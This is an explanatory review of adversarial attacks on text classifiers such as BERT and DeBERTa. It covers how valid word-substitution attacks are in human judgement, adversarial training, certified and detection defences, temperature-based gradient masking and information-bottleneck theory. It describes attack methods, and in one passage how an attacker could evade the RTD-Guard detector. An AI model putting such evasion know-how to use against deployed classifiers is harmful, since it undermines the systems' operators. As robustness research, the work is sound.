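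Text length probably matters too. Volunteers in Guo and colleagues' test gave the original label to 90.6% of altered IMDB reviews, compared with 70.4% of the much shorter MR texts. A long review expresses its sentiment in many places, so a few bad substitutions do less damage. Dyrmishi and colleagues used no text longer than 50 words and deliberately included many heavily altered ones, so their average may not represent what the attacks typically produce.

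People also struggle to write such texts. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) found that examples written by people preserved the sentiment less well than those made by algorithms, though the two sounded about equally natural.

The worst recent result comes from misinformation detection. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition to fool classifiers that judge the credibility of texts. At least two annotators compared each altered text with its original, and a third joined if they disagreed (CheckThat! Lab, *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset*, 2024). In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) report that their entry fooled the classifiers more than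 99% of the time on some tasks. However, the annotators judged that only 7% of its texts kept the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense.

All of the judged texts were fact-checking claims, where a single word can change the meaning, and nearly all targeted a model already trained on adversarial examples. Even so, an automatic measure gave the attack's texts for that task and model an average similarity to the originals of 0.84 out of 1. High automatic scores are therefore weak evidence that an attack preserves meaning.

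### Building AdvGLUE

Wang and colleagues tried to solve this problem in AdvGLUE by having people check the texts before testing any model on them. They drew on 14 methods across five GLUE tasks: SST-2, MNLI, two other inference tasks (RTE and QNLI), and QQP, which asks whether two questions are duplicates. Five of the methods, including TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger, alter words. Another five rephrase sentences or append distractions, such as a random web address. The other four, including ANLI and adversarial SQuAD, supply examples that people wrote or generated from templates.

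Wang and colleagues exempted the distractions and the human-made examples from the filters because they considered these texts valid by design or already checked. Texts from the other methods first went through automatic filters. They had to pass the transfer test on the three stand-in models, and word-level attacks could change no more than 15% of the words. The researchers kept the rephrased sentences that were most similar to the originals. Five annotators then labelled each remaining text, and at least four had to choose the original label.

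Annotators first practised on 20 unaltered examples and needed 85% correct to qualify. The finished test set contains 4,978 examples.

### Are 90% of the attacks' outputs invalid?

According to the paper's summary, automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples Wang and colleagues generated, for poor transfer or too many changed words. Of the rest, 30% to 40% were removed because annotators disagreed and another 20% to 30% because the label had changed, which leaves 30% to 50% of the texts shown to people as valid. The abstract says that around 90% of the generated examples change the meaning or mislead human annotators, but about 90% is the share that failed the filters overall, and most of those failed before any annotator saw them.

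The paper's detailed figures for the five word-level attacks allow a more exact calculation. On SST-2, the automatic filters removed 77.6% of the texts, so annotators saw 22.4%. The final set kept 10.4%, and 10.4 / 22.4 is about 47%. The other tasks work the same way:

| Task | Removed before human review | Annotators disagreed | Label changed | Kept | Valid share of texts shown to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
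| SST-2 | 77.6% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 10.4% | 47% |
| MNLI | 80.8% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 5.6% | 29% |
| RTE | 77.4% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 9.5% | 42% |
| QNLI | 82.1% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 30% |
| QQP | 84.7% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 32% |

So 53% to 71% of the texts that people read were invalid by this standard, which is still a serious problem but is lower than 90%. Poor transfer, in particular, doesn't make a text invalid, because a text that fools BERT but not RoBERTa may be a fair test of BERT.

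The human standard was also demanding. On unaltered examples, individual annotators' accuracy ranged from 80% on MNLI to 89% on SST-2. If their errors were independent, at least four out of five annotators would be right on about 75% of unaltered MNLI examples and 91% of those from SST-2. Some of the rejected texts were therefore probably no more ambiguous than unaltered ones. Judging whether two texts mean the same thing is also difficult. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two annotators agreed with a kappa of only 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

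Annotators did not rate the texts that the automatic filters removed, so we don't know how they would have judged them. The texts removed for having more than 15% of their words changed were probably worse than average. But the transfer filter may have kept an unusually large share of invalid texts, because a text whose correct label has changed should "fool" every competent model. This could help explain why TextFooler does so much worse here than in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues.

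### What is left after the bad texts go

Models still make many errors on the valid texts. BERT-large averages 34 on AdvGLUE and 86 on ordinary GLUE, while a single annotator matches the majority label on 85% to 92% of the filtered texts. Wang and colleagues kept only texts that had fooled BERT and RoBERTa models, so the low score shows that real errors exist but doesn't measure how often an attacker could find them.

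TextFooler initially flipped 95.4% of BERT's correct answers on SST-2, but only 9.0% when the altered text also had to pass every filter. The lower figure underestimates the success of an attacker who targets one model and doesn't need the text to fool others. Annotators judged 37% of the TextFooler texts they saw from SST-2 to be valid. If the same share held for all its successes, its valid success rate would be about 35%. This rough estimate suggests that BERT is much more robust than the unfiltered success rates imply, but still far from secure.

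Misspellings produce the fairest tests. Depending on the task, annotators accepted 46% to 78% of the TextBugger texts they saw, compared with 22% to 43% for TextFooler. They also agreed more about TextBugger texts. On SST-2 before filtering, kappa was 0.50 for TextBugger and at most 0.24 for the other word-level attacks. In one example, changing "bubble up" to "bybble up" made the models classify a positive sentence as negative. Readers can recover the original word from a misspelling like this, but not from a bad synonym.

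Misspellings, however, are easy to spot, and a spelling checker can undo many of them, which is why Dyrmishi and colleagues left them out of their study. Synonym swaps also make readers suspicious, at least in short texts. Participants thought a computer had altered 60% of the attacked reviews, but only 21% of the untouched ones. The swaps seem harder to spot in long documents. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), annotators experienced in academic writing tried to pick out the altered paragraph in an article and often missed synonym swaps, even though they knew the text had been altered.

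## How do adversarial training and other defences work?

Adversarial training, the most common defence, trains a model on inputs altered to make it fail. Some other methods prove that certain changes can't alter a prediction, while others try to detect altered texts. In a 2025 benchmark, a method called TTSO raised DeBERTa's accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 8.57% to 55.02%, but most of that gain probably comes from disrupting the attack rather than from making the model harder to fool.

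### Training on perturbed embeddings

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training texts. Adversarial training minimises the loss at the worst point near each text:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(X+\delta),\, y)\right].$$

Here $X$ contains the embeddings of the text's word pieces, $y$ is the correct label, and $\delta$ is a perturbation of size at most $\epsilon$ added to the embeddings. Finding the worst substitution of real words would take hundreds of queries per training text, whereas one backward pass gives the gradient for every embedding. The model can learn from perturbed embeddings even if they don't match actual words.

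Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for the worst perturbation in several steps:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi\left(\delta_t + \alpha \frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t \rVert}\right),$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ shrinks the result to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer than that. For example, take a single embedding of two numbers, with $\epsilon = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$, a current perturbation of (0.6, 0.6) and a gradient of (3, 4). The gradient has length 5, so the step adds half of (0.6, 0.8). This gives (0.9, 1.0), which has length 1.35. Dividing by 1.35 brings the new perturbation back to the limit, at (0.67, 0.74).

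Standard PGD training repeats this $K$ times and then updates the model using only the final perturbation. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) also uses the intermediate steps. The backward pass that computes the gradient for the perturbation can also compute the gradient for the model's parameters with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these parameter gradients over all $K$ steps before updating the model, so the model learns from $K$ perturbed versions of each text.

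FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall GLUE score from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8. Zhu and colleagues mainly aimed to improve these scores, which measure performance on unaltered text. In image recognition, by contrast, adversarial training can reduce accuracy on unaltered images by 10 to 15 percentage points.

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, changed the target of the perturbation. SMART looks for the perturbation that most changes the model's own output, whatever the correct label is, and adds a penalty to the loss:

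$$\mathcal{R}_s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_{\lVert \tilde{x}_i - x_i \rVert \le \epsilon} \ell_s\big(f(\tilde{x}_i), f(x_i)\big),$$

where $\ell_s$ measures the difference between two sets of label probabilities. A second penalty stops the model's predictions from moving too far from those of a running average of its earlier versions. SMART helped most where training data was scarce. It raised BERT-base's accuracy on RTE, a small inference dataset, from 63.5% to 71.2%, but only from 92.9% to 93.0% on SST-2.

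ALUM, a 2020 method, uses a similar penalty during pretraining as well as fine-tuning. TA-VAT, from the same year, stores the perturbations it finds for each word piece and starts from them when that piece appears again. It also limits the size of the perturbation to each piece, as well as to the whole text.

These methods can make a model stable in a region too small to contain any synonyms. The SMART experiments changed each number in an embedding by at most 0.00001, while replacing a word changes the embedding far more. FreeLB also limits the size of perturbations fairly tightly. Li and colleagues removed this limit in their variant, FreeLB++, and took more search steps so that the perturbations could grow larger. Under TextFooler attacks on AG News, FreeLB++ was 13.6 percentage points more accurate than RanMASK, the best earlier defence.

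### Training on ready-made adversarial texts

A simpler approach is to attack a trained model, add the altered texts to the training data with their original labels, and train again. The benefit depends heavily on which attack produced the texts. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports results for DeBERTa trained on film-review sentences from MR and on misspelled versions produced by DeepWordBug. Accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 20.1% to 37.4%, but only from 17.8% to 22.4% under TextFooler and from 31.4% to 34.7% under BAE. Accuracy on unaltered text fell from 89.0% to 87.1%.

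This method also assumes that the original labels are still correct. If an attack has turned "riveting" into "baffling", training on the altered review with its old label teaches the model to ignore a real change in meaning.

The examples added to the training data cover only a tiny fraction of the possible substitutions. Two methods, DNE and ASCC, instead train on blends of a word's embedding with those of its synonyms, which covers the whole region between them. But they need a list of synonyms in advance, and an attacker may use words that aren't on it. In tests by Raina and colleagues, ASCC raised accuracy under the DeepWordBug attack from 20.1% to 26.8% but lowered it under TextFooler from 17.8% to 15.1%.

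### Certified defences

Certified defences aim to prove that no change within a stated set, such as replacing words with synonyms, can alter a model's prediction. A proof is useful because a model that withstands one attack may still fail against a better one, and there are usually far too many combinations of synonyms to test one by one.

Interval bound propagation avoids this by tracking ranges of values. For each word, it finds the lowest and highest values of each number in the embedding across the word and its synonyms. It then calculates the resulting range at every layer. If a unit computes $2a - b$, with $a$ between 0.2 and 0.5 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.1 and 0.9. If the correct label's lowest possible final score is above every other label's highest, no combination of the listed synonyms can change the prediction.

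The ranges are usually too wide, because they include combinations of values that no actual text produces. For example, even if two quantities always rise and fall together, the method allows one to be at its highest while the other is at its lowest. These errors build up from layer to layer, and training a model to keep its ranges narrow makes it less accurate. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) reports that interval training reduced clean accuracy from 89.7% to 81.7% for a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short patterns of words, on IMDB, and from 74.7% to 54.3% for an LSTM on a question-topic dataset from Yahoo.

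Randomised smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and takes a vote. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works with any architecture. SAFER makes the copies by replacing words with random synonyms. A word and its synonym usually share other synonyms, so if an attacker swaps one for the other, many of the random copies could have come from either text. This limits how far the swap can shift the vote.

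RanMASK hides random words instead. Copies in which all the attacker's changes are hidden are identical to copies of the original text. If the text has $L$ words, each copy leaves $k$ visible, and the attacker changes $d$, the share of votes for a label can shift by at most

$$1 - \binom{L-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{L}{k}.$$

For a 44-word news item with four words visible in each copy, changing two words can shift a label's share of the vote by at most 17.5 percentage points. A label with more than 67.5% of the vote will therefore keep its majority whichever two words the attacker changes. The defender estimates the vote from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Every prediction also requires many runs of the model. In the AG News tests by Li and colleagues, SAFER reduced accuracy on clean text by almost nothing, while RanMASK reduced it by about 3 percentage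 points.

Interval bounds and SAFER need the attacker's synonym list because their proofs only cover words on the list the defender used. BERT-Attack chooses replacements by context, so it can easily pick a word that isn't on that list. Li and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that the defender knows the attacker's list. RanMASK's proof allows any replacement word but limits how many words the attacker can change. It therefore covers replacing "good" with "bad", where the prediction *should* change. All these methods guarantee only that a prediction is stable, so it may still be wrong.

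S-GBT, the method that Bouri and colleagues developed, limits how steeply a model's output can change and how much that steepness can vary. If $M_j$ is the largest possible slope of an output $F$ with respect to input $j$, and $T_{jk}$ is the largest possible second derivative, then

$$|F(x+\delta) - F(x)| \le \sum_j M_j|\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{jk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|.$$

Training penalises both $M$ and $T$. But $M$ already limits the slope at every possible input, so the first sum alone bounds the change, and adding the second only loosens the bound. Any benefit from penalising $T$ must come from its effect on training.

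On IMDB, S-GBT raised an LSTM's accuracy under PWWS from 0.2% to 86.1%, while clean accuracy fell only from 89.1% to 88.4%. The largest reported improvement was on Yahoo, where a CNN trained with S-GBT reached 90.7% under an attack that searches for combinations of replacements, compared with 67.3% for an earlier method that only penalises slopes. However, Bouri and colleagues attacked only texts that each model already classified correctly, and clean accuracy was 63.3% with S-GBT and 72.8% with the earlier method. As a share of all texts, the results are about 57% and 49%, a gain of 8 percentage points rather than 23.

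Bouri and colleagues call these figures certified accuracy, but the figures come from running attacks and don't measure how many predictions are proven robust. S-GBT's formulas cover only LSTMs and CNNs, so the method doesn't yet apply to BERT-style models.

### Detecting altered texts

A defender can also leave the model unchanged and look for signs of tampering. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with ELECTRA, whose pretraining involves the similar task of identifying words in a text that another network has replaced.

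RTD-Guard masks the five word pieces that ELECTRA rates most likely to be replacements, then measures how much this changes the classifier's confidence in the label it gave the unmasked text. If the change is more than about 0.3, RTD-Guard flags the text. In one example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a news item about an email scam, and BERT's label changed from science and technology to world news. Masking the suspicious pieces restored the science and technology label with 96% confidence.

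The tests used BERT classifiers on AG News, IMDB and Yelp, with four word-substitution attacks. At a 10% false-alarm rate on unaltered texts, RTD-Guard detected 96.3% to 100% of the altered texts. On AG News, a method that flags texts to which a language model assigns low probability detected 69.5% of the texts altered by TextFooler but only 23.0% of those altered by BAE. RTD-Guard took 35.3 seconds to process 2,444 texts, about four times as long as running the classifier alone.

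A 10% false alarm rate would be a serious problem if attacks were rare. If 10 texts in every 1,000 were adversarial, RTD-Guard would catch nearly all of them but would also flag 99 of the other 990, so about 91% of its alarms would be false. The attacks in these tests were also not designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knew about RTD-Guard could run ELECTRA during the search and reject any replacement that looked suspicious, which would probably make detection much harder.

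### The "Tougher Text" benchmark

In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) compared defences that work with any architecture and need no synonym list. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on four classification datasets: SST-2, MR, MRPC (whether two sentences are paraphrases) and SciTail (whether one sentence entails another). They also ran smaller tests on commonsense questions and with BGE-M3, a newer text-embedding model. For classification, they attacked every text in each test set with TextFooler and TextBugger, whereas many earlier studies used only a small sample.

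Besides PGD, FreeLB and TA-VAT, the benchmark includes several methods that try to prevent overconfidence:

- Flooding-X keeps the training loss near a chosen level instead of letting it fall towards zero.
- Label smoothing trains the model towards a probability of, say, 0.9 for the correct label instead of 1, and spreads the rest over all the labels. The benchmark also includes an adversarial version.
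- TTSO divides the model's scores by a constant, called the temperature, during training.

The table gives the results for DeBERTa-base on SST-2. The training times are for RoBERTa-base on the same dataset, relative to ordinary training.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextBugger | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.22% | 8.57% | 39.65% | 1 |
| PGD | 94.67% | 8.73% | 38.88% | 6.3 |
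| FreeLB | 95.22% | 10.32% | 44.10% | 2.6 |
| TA-VAT | 95.83% | 11.04% | 47.01% | 4.2 |
| Flooding-X | 95.22% | 7.36% | 31.74% | 1.2 |
| Label smoothing | 95.22% | 22.24% | 54.48% | 1.1 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 95.55% | 15.76% | 52.22% | 1.2 |
| TTSO | 95.66% | 55.02% | 65.84% | 1.1 |

Adversarial training on embeddings was slow and barely helped against TextFooler. TTSO appeared to do much better with almost no overhead. The pattern was similar for BERT, whose accuracy rose from 6.59% to 41.63%. The gains were smaller on SciTail, where TTSO raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 47.04% to 55.13%. They nearly disappeared on SIQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations, where RoBERTa improved only from 57.98% to 59.21%.

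Wang and Lin also proposed TTSO++, which adjusts the temperature for each text using the entropy $H(p)$ of the model's prediction:

$$T = 10 + 0.5\,H(p).$$

The paper states at one point that uncertain predictions should get a lower temperature, but its formula gives them a higher one. With two labels, the entropy is at most 0.69 in the natural-log units that such code normally uses, so the temperature only varies between 10 and 10.35. TTSO++ scored 56.07% in the SST-2 test, about 1 percentage point above TTSO, a difference within the margin of sampling error for 1,821 texts.

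### How much of TTSO's gain is real?

Raina and colleagues, who introduced the method behind TTSO, also showed why its results can mislead. With a temperature $T$, the softmax formula that turns the model's label scores $l_c$ into probabilities becomes

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(l_c/T)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i/T)}.$$

A high temperature during training brings the probabilities closer together, so the model's scores have to be further apart to reach the same confidence. Raina and colleagues suggest that these wider gaps make it harder for an attacker to change the label. But the temperature returns to 1 after training, and the wide gaps then make the model extremely overconfident.

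This can mislead TextFooler, which looks for words whose deletion lowers the correct label's probability. Suppose a two-label model trained at $T = 10$ gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 at that temperature, and deleting a word lowers it to 0.90. At $T = 1$, the same deletion raises the wrong label's probability from about $2 \times 10^{-13}$ to $3 \times 10^{-10}$. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds the correct label's probability to exactly 1 in both cases, so the word appears to have no importance.

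Raina and colleagues showed how strong this effect is by rescaling the scores of an ordinary DeBERTa model, already trained on MR, to make it overconfident. The rescaling changed none of the model's predictions, so every adversarial example still worked. But TextFooler often failed to find them, and accuracy under attack rose from 17.8% to 54.4%. Its word rankings for the original and rescaled models had an average correlation of only 0.29. This is a case of gradient obfuscation, even though TextFooler doesn't compute gradients.

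An attacker who can access the scores can undo the effect. Raina and colleagues choose a new temperature that best matches the model's probabilities to its accuracy on ordinary texts. They attack this recalibrated version, then try the altered texts on the original model. Changing the temperature divides all the scores by the same number, which never changes which is highest, so any text that fools one version also fools the other.

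DeBERTa trained on MR at a temperature of 200 had an accuracy under TextFooler of 56.6% before recalibration and 26.8% after it. A model trained at the normal temperature scored 18.8% after recalibration, so the real gain from the high temperature was about 8 percentage points.

Wang and Lin used a temperature of 10 and ran the attacks with their default settings, which don't recalibrate the model. They report that TTSO raised DeBERTa's accuracy on MR under TextFooler from 9.9% to 47.8%, a gain of 38 percentage points. In the recalibrated tests by Raina and colleagues, training at the same temperature raised accuracy by only 4.4 points, to 23.2%. The two studies' models and training differ somewhat, but most of TTSO's advantage in the benchmark probably comes from the test set-up. Wang and Lin attribute TTSO's success to correcting overconfidence, but Raina and colleagues found the opposite.

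Even the smaller gain doesn't appear on every dataset. On AG News, training at a temperature of 20 reduced recalibrated accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5%. On a dataset of emotions in tweets, it made almost no difference.

Overconfidence can also arise by accident. Some training code rescales the gradients to a standard size before each update, and Raina and colleagues found that this made DeBERTa almost 100% confident in nearly every prediction. With rescaling, PGD training appeared to give 58.0% accuracy under TextFooler on MR, but recalibration reduced this to 17.7%. Without rescaling, PGD training gave 19.9% both before and after recalibration, only about 2 percentage points better than no defence.

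## Why might limiting information make a model more robust?

An information bottleneck limits what a model keeps from its inputs, whereas adversarial training changes the inputs themselves. The bottleneck trains an internal representation to predict the label while carrying as little information about the text as possible. If the representation doesn't record a detail, an attacker can't exploit that detail. This reasoning works for details unrelated to the label, but fragile cues are often good predictors of the label, and compression alone doesn't push the model to drop them.

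### The information bottleneck objective

Let $X$ be the text, $Y$ its label and $T$ the representation, such as BERT's final CLS vector. Training aims to maximise

$$I(Y;T) - \beta\, I(X;T).$$

The first term rewards information about the label, and the second penalizes information about the text, with $\beta$ as the penalty per bit. With $\beta = 0.1$, keeping one more bit about the text improves the objective only if it adds more than 0.1 bits about the label. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) points out that with $\beta = 0$, copying the entire text into $T$ would be an optimal solution.

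If $\beta$ is 1 or more, the model can do no better on the objective than ignore the text. The model computes $T$ from the text alone, so $T$ can't contain more information about the label than about the text. The objective is therefore at most $(1-\beta)\,I(X;T)$, which is never above zero, and a representation that ignores the text scores exactly zero. *Adversarial Information Bottleneck* (Zhai and Zhang, 2021) discusses this trivial solution. In practice, a model can fail at a much smaller $\beta$. On handwritten digits, Alemi and colleagues found that errors rose sharply once $\beta$ passed about 0.01, when $T$ no longer carried the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart.

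The idea comes from data compression. Rate-distortion theory describes the shortest code for a signal at a given loss of quality, but someone first has to decide how to measure quality. For a speech recording, the right measure depends on the purpose. A transcript needs far fewer bits than the sound, but it doesn't preserve the speaker's voice. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) replaced the quality measure with a second variable, $Y$, such as the words spoken or the speaker's identity, and looked for the shortest code that preserves a given amount of information about $Y$.

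Tishby and colleagues put $\beta$ on the other term, minimising $I(X;T) - \beta\,I(Y;T)$, so in their paper a high $\beta$ means *less* compression. They showed that the best code satisfies

$$p(t \mid x) \propto p(t)\,\exp\!\big(-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\,p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid t)\,]\big).$$

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q] = \sum p \log (p/q)$, which is zero if two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The formula means that two inputs tend to share a code if they imply similar label probabilities, even if the texts look very different. An ideal bottleneck for sentiment could therefore give a one-line rave review and a long favourable review the same representation.

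### The argument for robustness

Zhai and Zhang divide the information in a representation $T$ into relevant information, which helps predict the label, and nuisance information, which doesn't. In a review, the choice between "film" and "movie" is probably nuisance information. If $T$ doesn't record which word the reviewer used, swapping one for the other can't change the prediction.

Wang and colleagues argue for limiting information in InfoBERT because they think "excessive and noisy information" causes some of the models' vulnerability. They also prove an upper limit on how much the embeddings of ordinary and adversarial texts can differ in the information they carry about the label. The limit falls as the embeddings carry less information about the words. But lowering the limit doesn't guarantee a smaller difference, because the actual difference may already have been well below it.

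Alemi and colleagues give another reason, based on noise. Their encoder, the part of the network that produces $T$, maps each input to a distribution of possible vectors and draws one at random. If a small change to the input shifts this distribution only slightly, the classifier will receive much the same vectors as before. That assumption may not hold when an attacker has chosen a small change to cause a large shift.

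Researchers disagree about how convincing the case for limiting information is. Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2024), in *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning*, present the bottleneck as a simple way to make classifiers significantly more robust. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, had written that nobody had clearly explained how it would improve robustness. Zhai and Zhang accept the principle but find noise-based versions much less impressive at resisting attacks than at discarding nuisance information.

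### Why training uses bounds

Calculating $I(X;T)$ exactly requires $p(t)$, the distribution of representations over all possible texts. This distribution is a mixture with one component for every text, and Barber and Agakov's *The IM Algorithm* identifies the entropy of such a mixture as the main obstacle. Exact methods exist only for special cases, such as variables with few possible values and Gaussian variables.

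Training therefore uses bounds. To increase a quantity, one can raise a lower bound, since the true value can't fall below it. To reduce a quantity, one needs an upper bound. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020) note in *CLUB* that lower bounds are unsuitable for this purpose, because a lower bound can fall while the true value stays high.

### The label term and cross-entropy

The information that $T$ carries about the label is

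$$I(Y;T) = H(Y) + \mathbb{E}[\log p(y \mid t)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the data. The true probability $p(y \mid t)$ is unknown, but the classification head provides an estimate, $q(y \mid t)$. For any given $t$, the average of $\log p(y \mid t) - \log q(y \mid t)$ is a KL divergence, so it can't be negative. Replacing $p$ with $q$ therefore gives a lower bound:

$$I(Y;T) \ge H(Y) + \mathbb{E}[\log q(y \mid t)].$$

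The last term is the negative of the cross-entropy loss, and $H(Y)$ depends only on the data, so ordinary fine-tuning, which reduces cross-entropy, already raises a lower bound on $I(Y;T)$. If a two-way label is balanced and the average loss is 0.2 bits, $T$ must carry at least 0.8 bits about the label. Barber and Agakov originally used the bound to recover the input of a noisy channel from its output. In the bottleneck, the label takes the place of the channel's input.

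### Two upper bounds for the compression term

The information about the text is the average divergence between the distribution of $T$ for one text and its distribution over all texts:

$$I(X;T) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}[\,p(t \mid x)\,\|\,p(t)\,].$$

Alemi and colleagues replace the unknown $p(t)$ with a fixed distribution $r(t)$. This can only increase the result:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}[\,p(t \mid x)\,\|\,r(t)\,] = I(X;T) + \mathrm{KL}[\,p(t)\,\|\,r(t)\,] \ge I(X;T).$$

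Their $r(t)$ is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension. The encoder outputs a mean $\mu_k$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_k$ for each number in $T$, which gives a simple formula for the cost of one text:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\mu_k^2 + \sigma_k^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_k^2\right).$$

The result is in nats, each equal to 1.44 bits. It is zero for a number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 2.9 bits for a number with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Reducing the second number's standard deviation to 0.1 makes it more precise and raises the result to 5.5 bits. With no noise, the result would be infinite. The training loss is cross-entropy plus $\beta$ times this result. The program computes each number as $\mu_k + \sigma_k \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise, so it can calculate gradients for $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ despite the random draw.

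Cheng and colleagues avoid choosing a fixed distribution. Their contrastive log-ratio upper bound (CLUB) is

$$I_{\text{CLUB}} = \mathbb{E}_{p(x,t)}[\log p(t \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(t)}[\log p(t \mid x)].$$

The first average is over positive pairs, which match a text with its own representation. The second is over negative pairs, which match a text with the representation of a randomly chosen text. If $T$ carries no information about the text, the two averages are equal and the bound is zero. Otherwise, positive pairs have the higher average.

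Subtracting the true $I(X;T)$ from CLUB leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(t)}\big[\log p(t) - \mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\log p(t \mid x)\big].$$

Since $p(t)$ is the average of $p(t \mid x)$ over all texts, and the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), this gap can't be negative, so CLUB is an upper bound. If $p(t \mid x)$ is unknown, a second network can approximate it, but the resulting estimate is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. Cheng and colleagues show that if the estimate falls below the true value, the error is smaller than the network's approximation error.

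A simple case shows how much the two bounds can differ. Let $X$ be a single number drawn from a standard Gaussian, and let $T$ be $X$ plus Gaussian noise.

| Standard deviation of the noise | True $I(X;T)$ | Bound with fixed Gaussian | CLUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 bits | 0.72 bits | 1.44 bits |
| 0.1 | 3.33 bits | 3.33 bits | 144 bits |

The fixed Gaussian does well here because it happens to be close to the true distribution of $T$. Adding 10 to every value of $T$ would not change how much information it carries, but it would add 72 bits to the fixed-Gaussian bound and nothing to CLUB. The same $\beta$ can therefore lead to very different amounts of compression, depending on the bound.

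### InfoNCE and negative pairs

Some methods also increase the information that two representations share, which requires a lower bound on that information. InfoBERT does this for the sentence vector and the embeddings of selected words. It uses the InfoNCE bound, which *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced for learning from unlabelled speech, images and text.

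InfoNCE turns the problem into a multiple-choice test. The model sees a context $c$, such as the first part of a speech recording, and $N$ candidates for what comes next. One candidate $x^+$ really belongs to the context (the positive), and the other $N-1$ are random samples (the negatives). A network gives every candidate a positive score $f$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{f(x^+, c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(x_j, c)}\right], \qquad I(X;C) \ge \log N - \mathcal{L}.$$

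A model that gives all candidates the same score has a loss of $\log N$, so the bound is zero. If there are eight candidates and the model always gives the positive candidate a probability of one half, the loss is 1 bit and the two variables share at least $3 - 1 = 2$ bits of information. Even with perfect scoring, the bound can't exceed $\log N$, which is 6 bits for 64 candidates.

The original derivation of InfoNCE as a lower bound on mutual information relied on an approximation. Poole, Ozair and colleagues gave the first full proof in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019). However, InfoNCE is a poor measure of mutual information. If the true value is 2 bits, the bound reaches at most 1.19 bits with four candidates and 1.93 bits with 64, according to Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025).

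### When the fragile cue is the better predictor

As a hypothetical example, suppose a sentiment dataset contains two cues. One is a word that agrees with the label 95% of the time but is easy for an attacker to change. The other is the reviewer's overall recommendation, which agrees with the label 90% of the time and is hard to change. Positive and negative are equally common for both cues and for the label, so each cue takes one bit to store. The word carries 0.71 bits of information about the label, and the recommendation carries 0.53.

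The table assumes that $T$ must keep a cue whole or drop it, and that the two cues make their errors independently.

| What $T$ keeps | $I(X;T)$ | $I(Y;T)$ | Objective, $\beta = 0.1$ | Objective, $\beta = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fragile cue | 1 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Robust cue | 1 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Both | 1.58 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the best choice is to keep both cues. Between about 0.2 and 0.71, it is to keep only the fragile cue, and above 0.71 it is to keep neither. Keeping only the robust cue is never best, because it incurs the same penalty as keeping only the fragile cue but provides less information about the label.

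A classifier that relies on the fragile cue is 95% accurate on ordinary text, but its accuracy under attack is zero if the attacker can always reverse the cue. A classifier that relies on the robust cue is 90% accurate with or without an attack. Keeping both cues doesn't solve the problem, because the most accurate classifier for ordinary text follows the fragile cue whenever the two disagree. More compression doesn't help either, because it removes the information that a robust classifier would need.

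Zhang and colleagues describe non-robust features as "highly predictive", but they expect the bottleneck to remove them along with information unrelated to the task. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a highly predictive feature is related to the task by definition, at least when mutual information is the measure.

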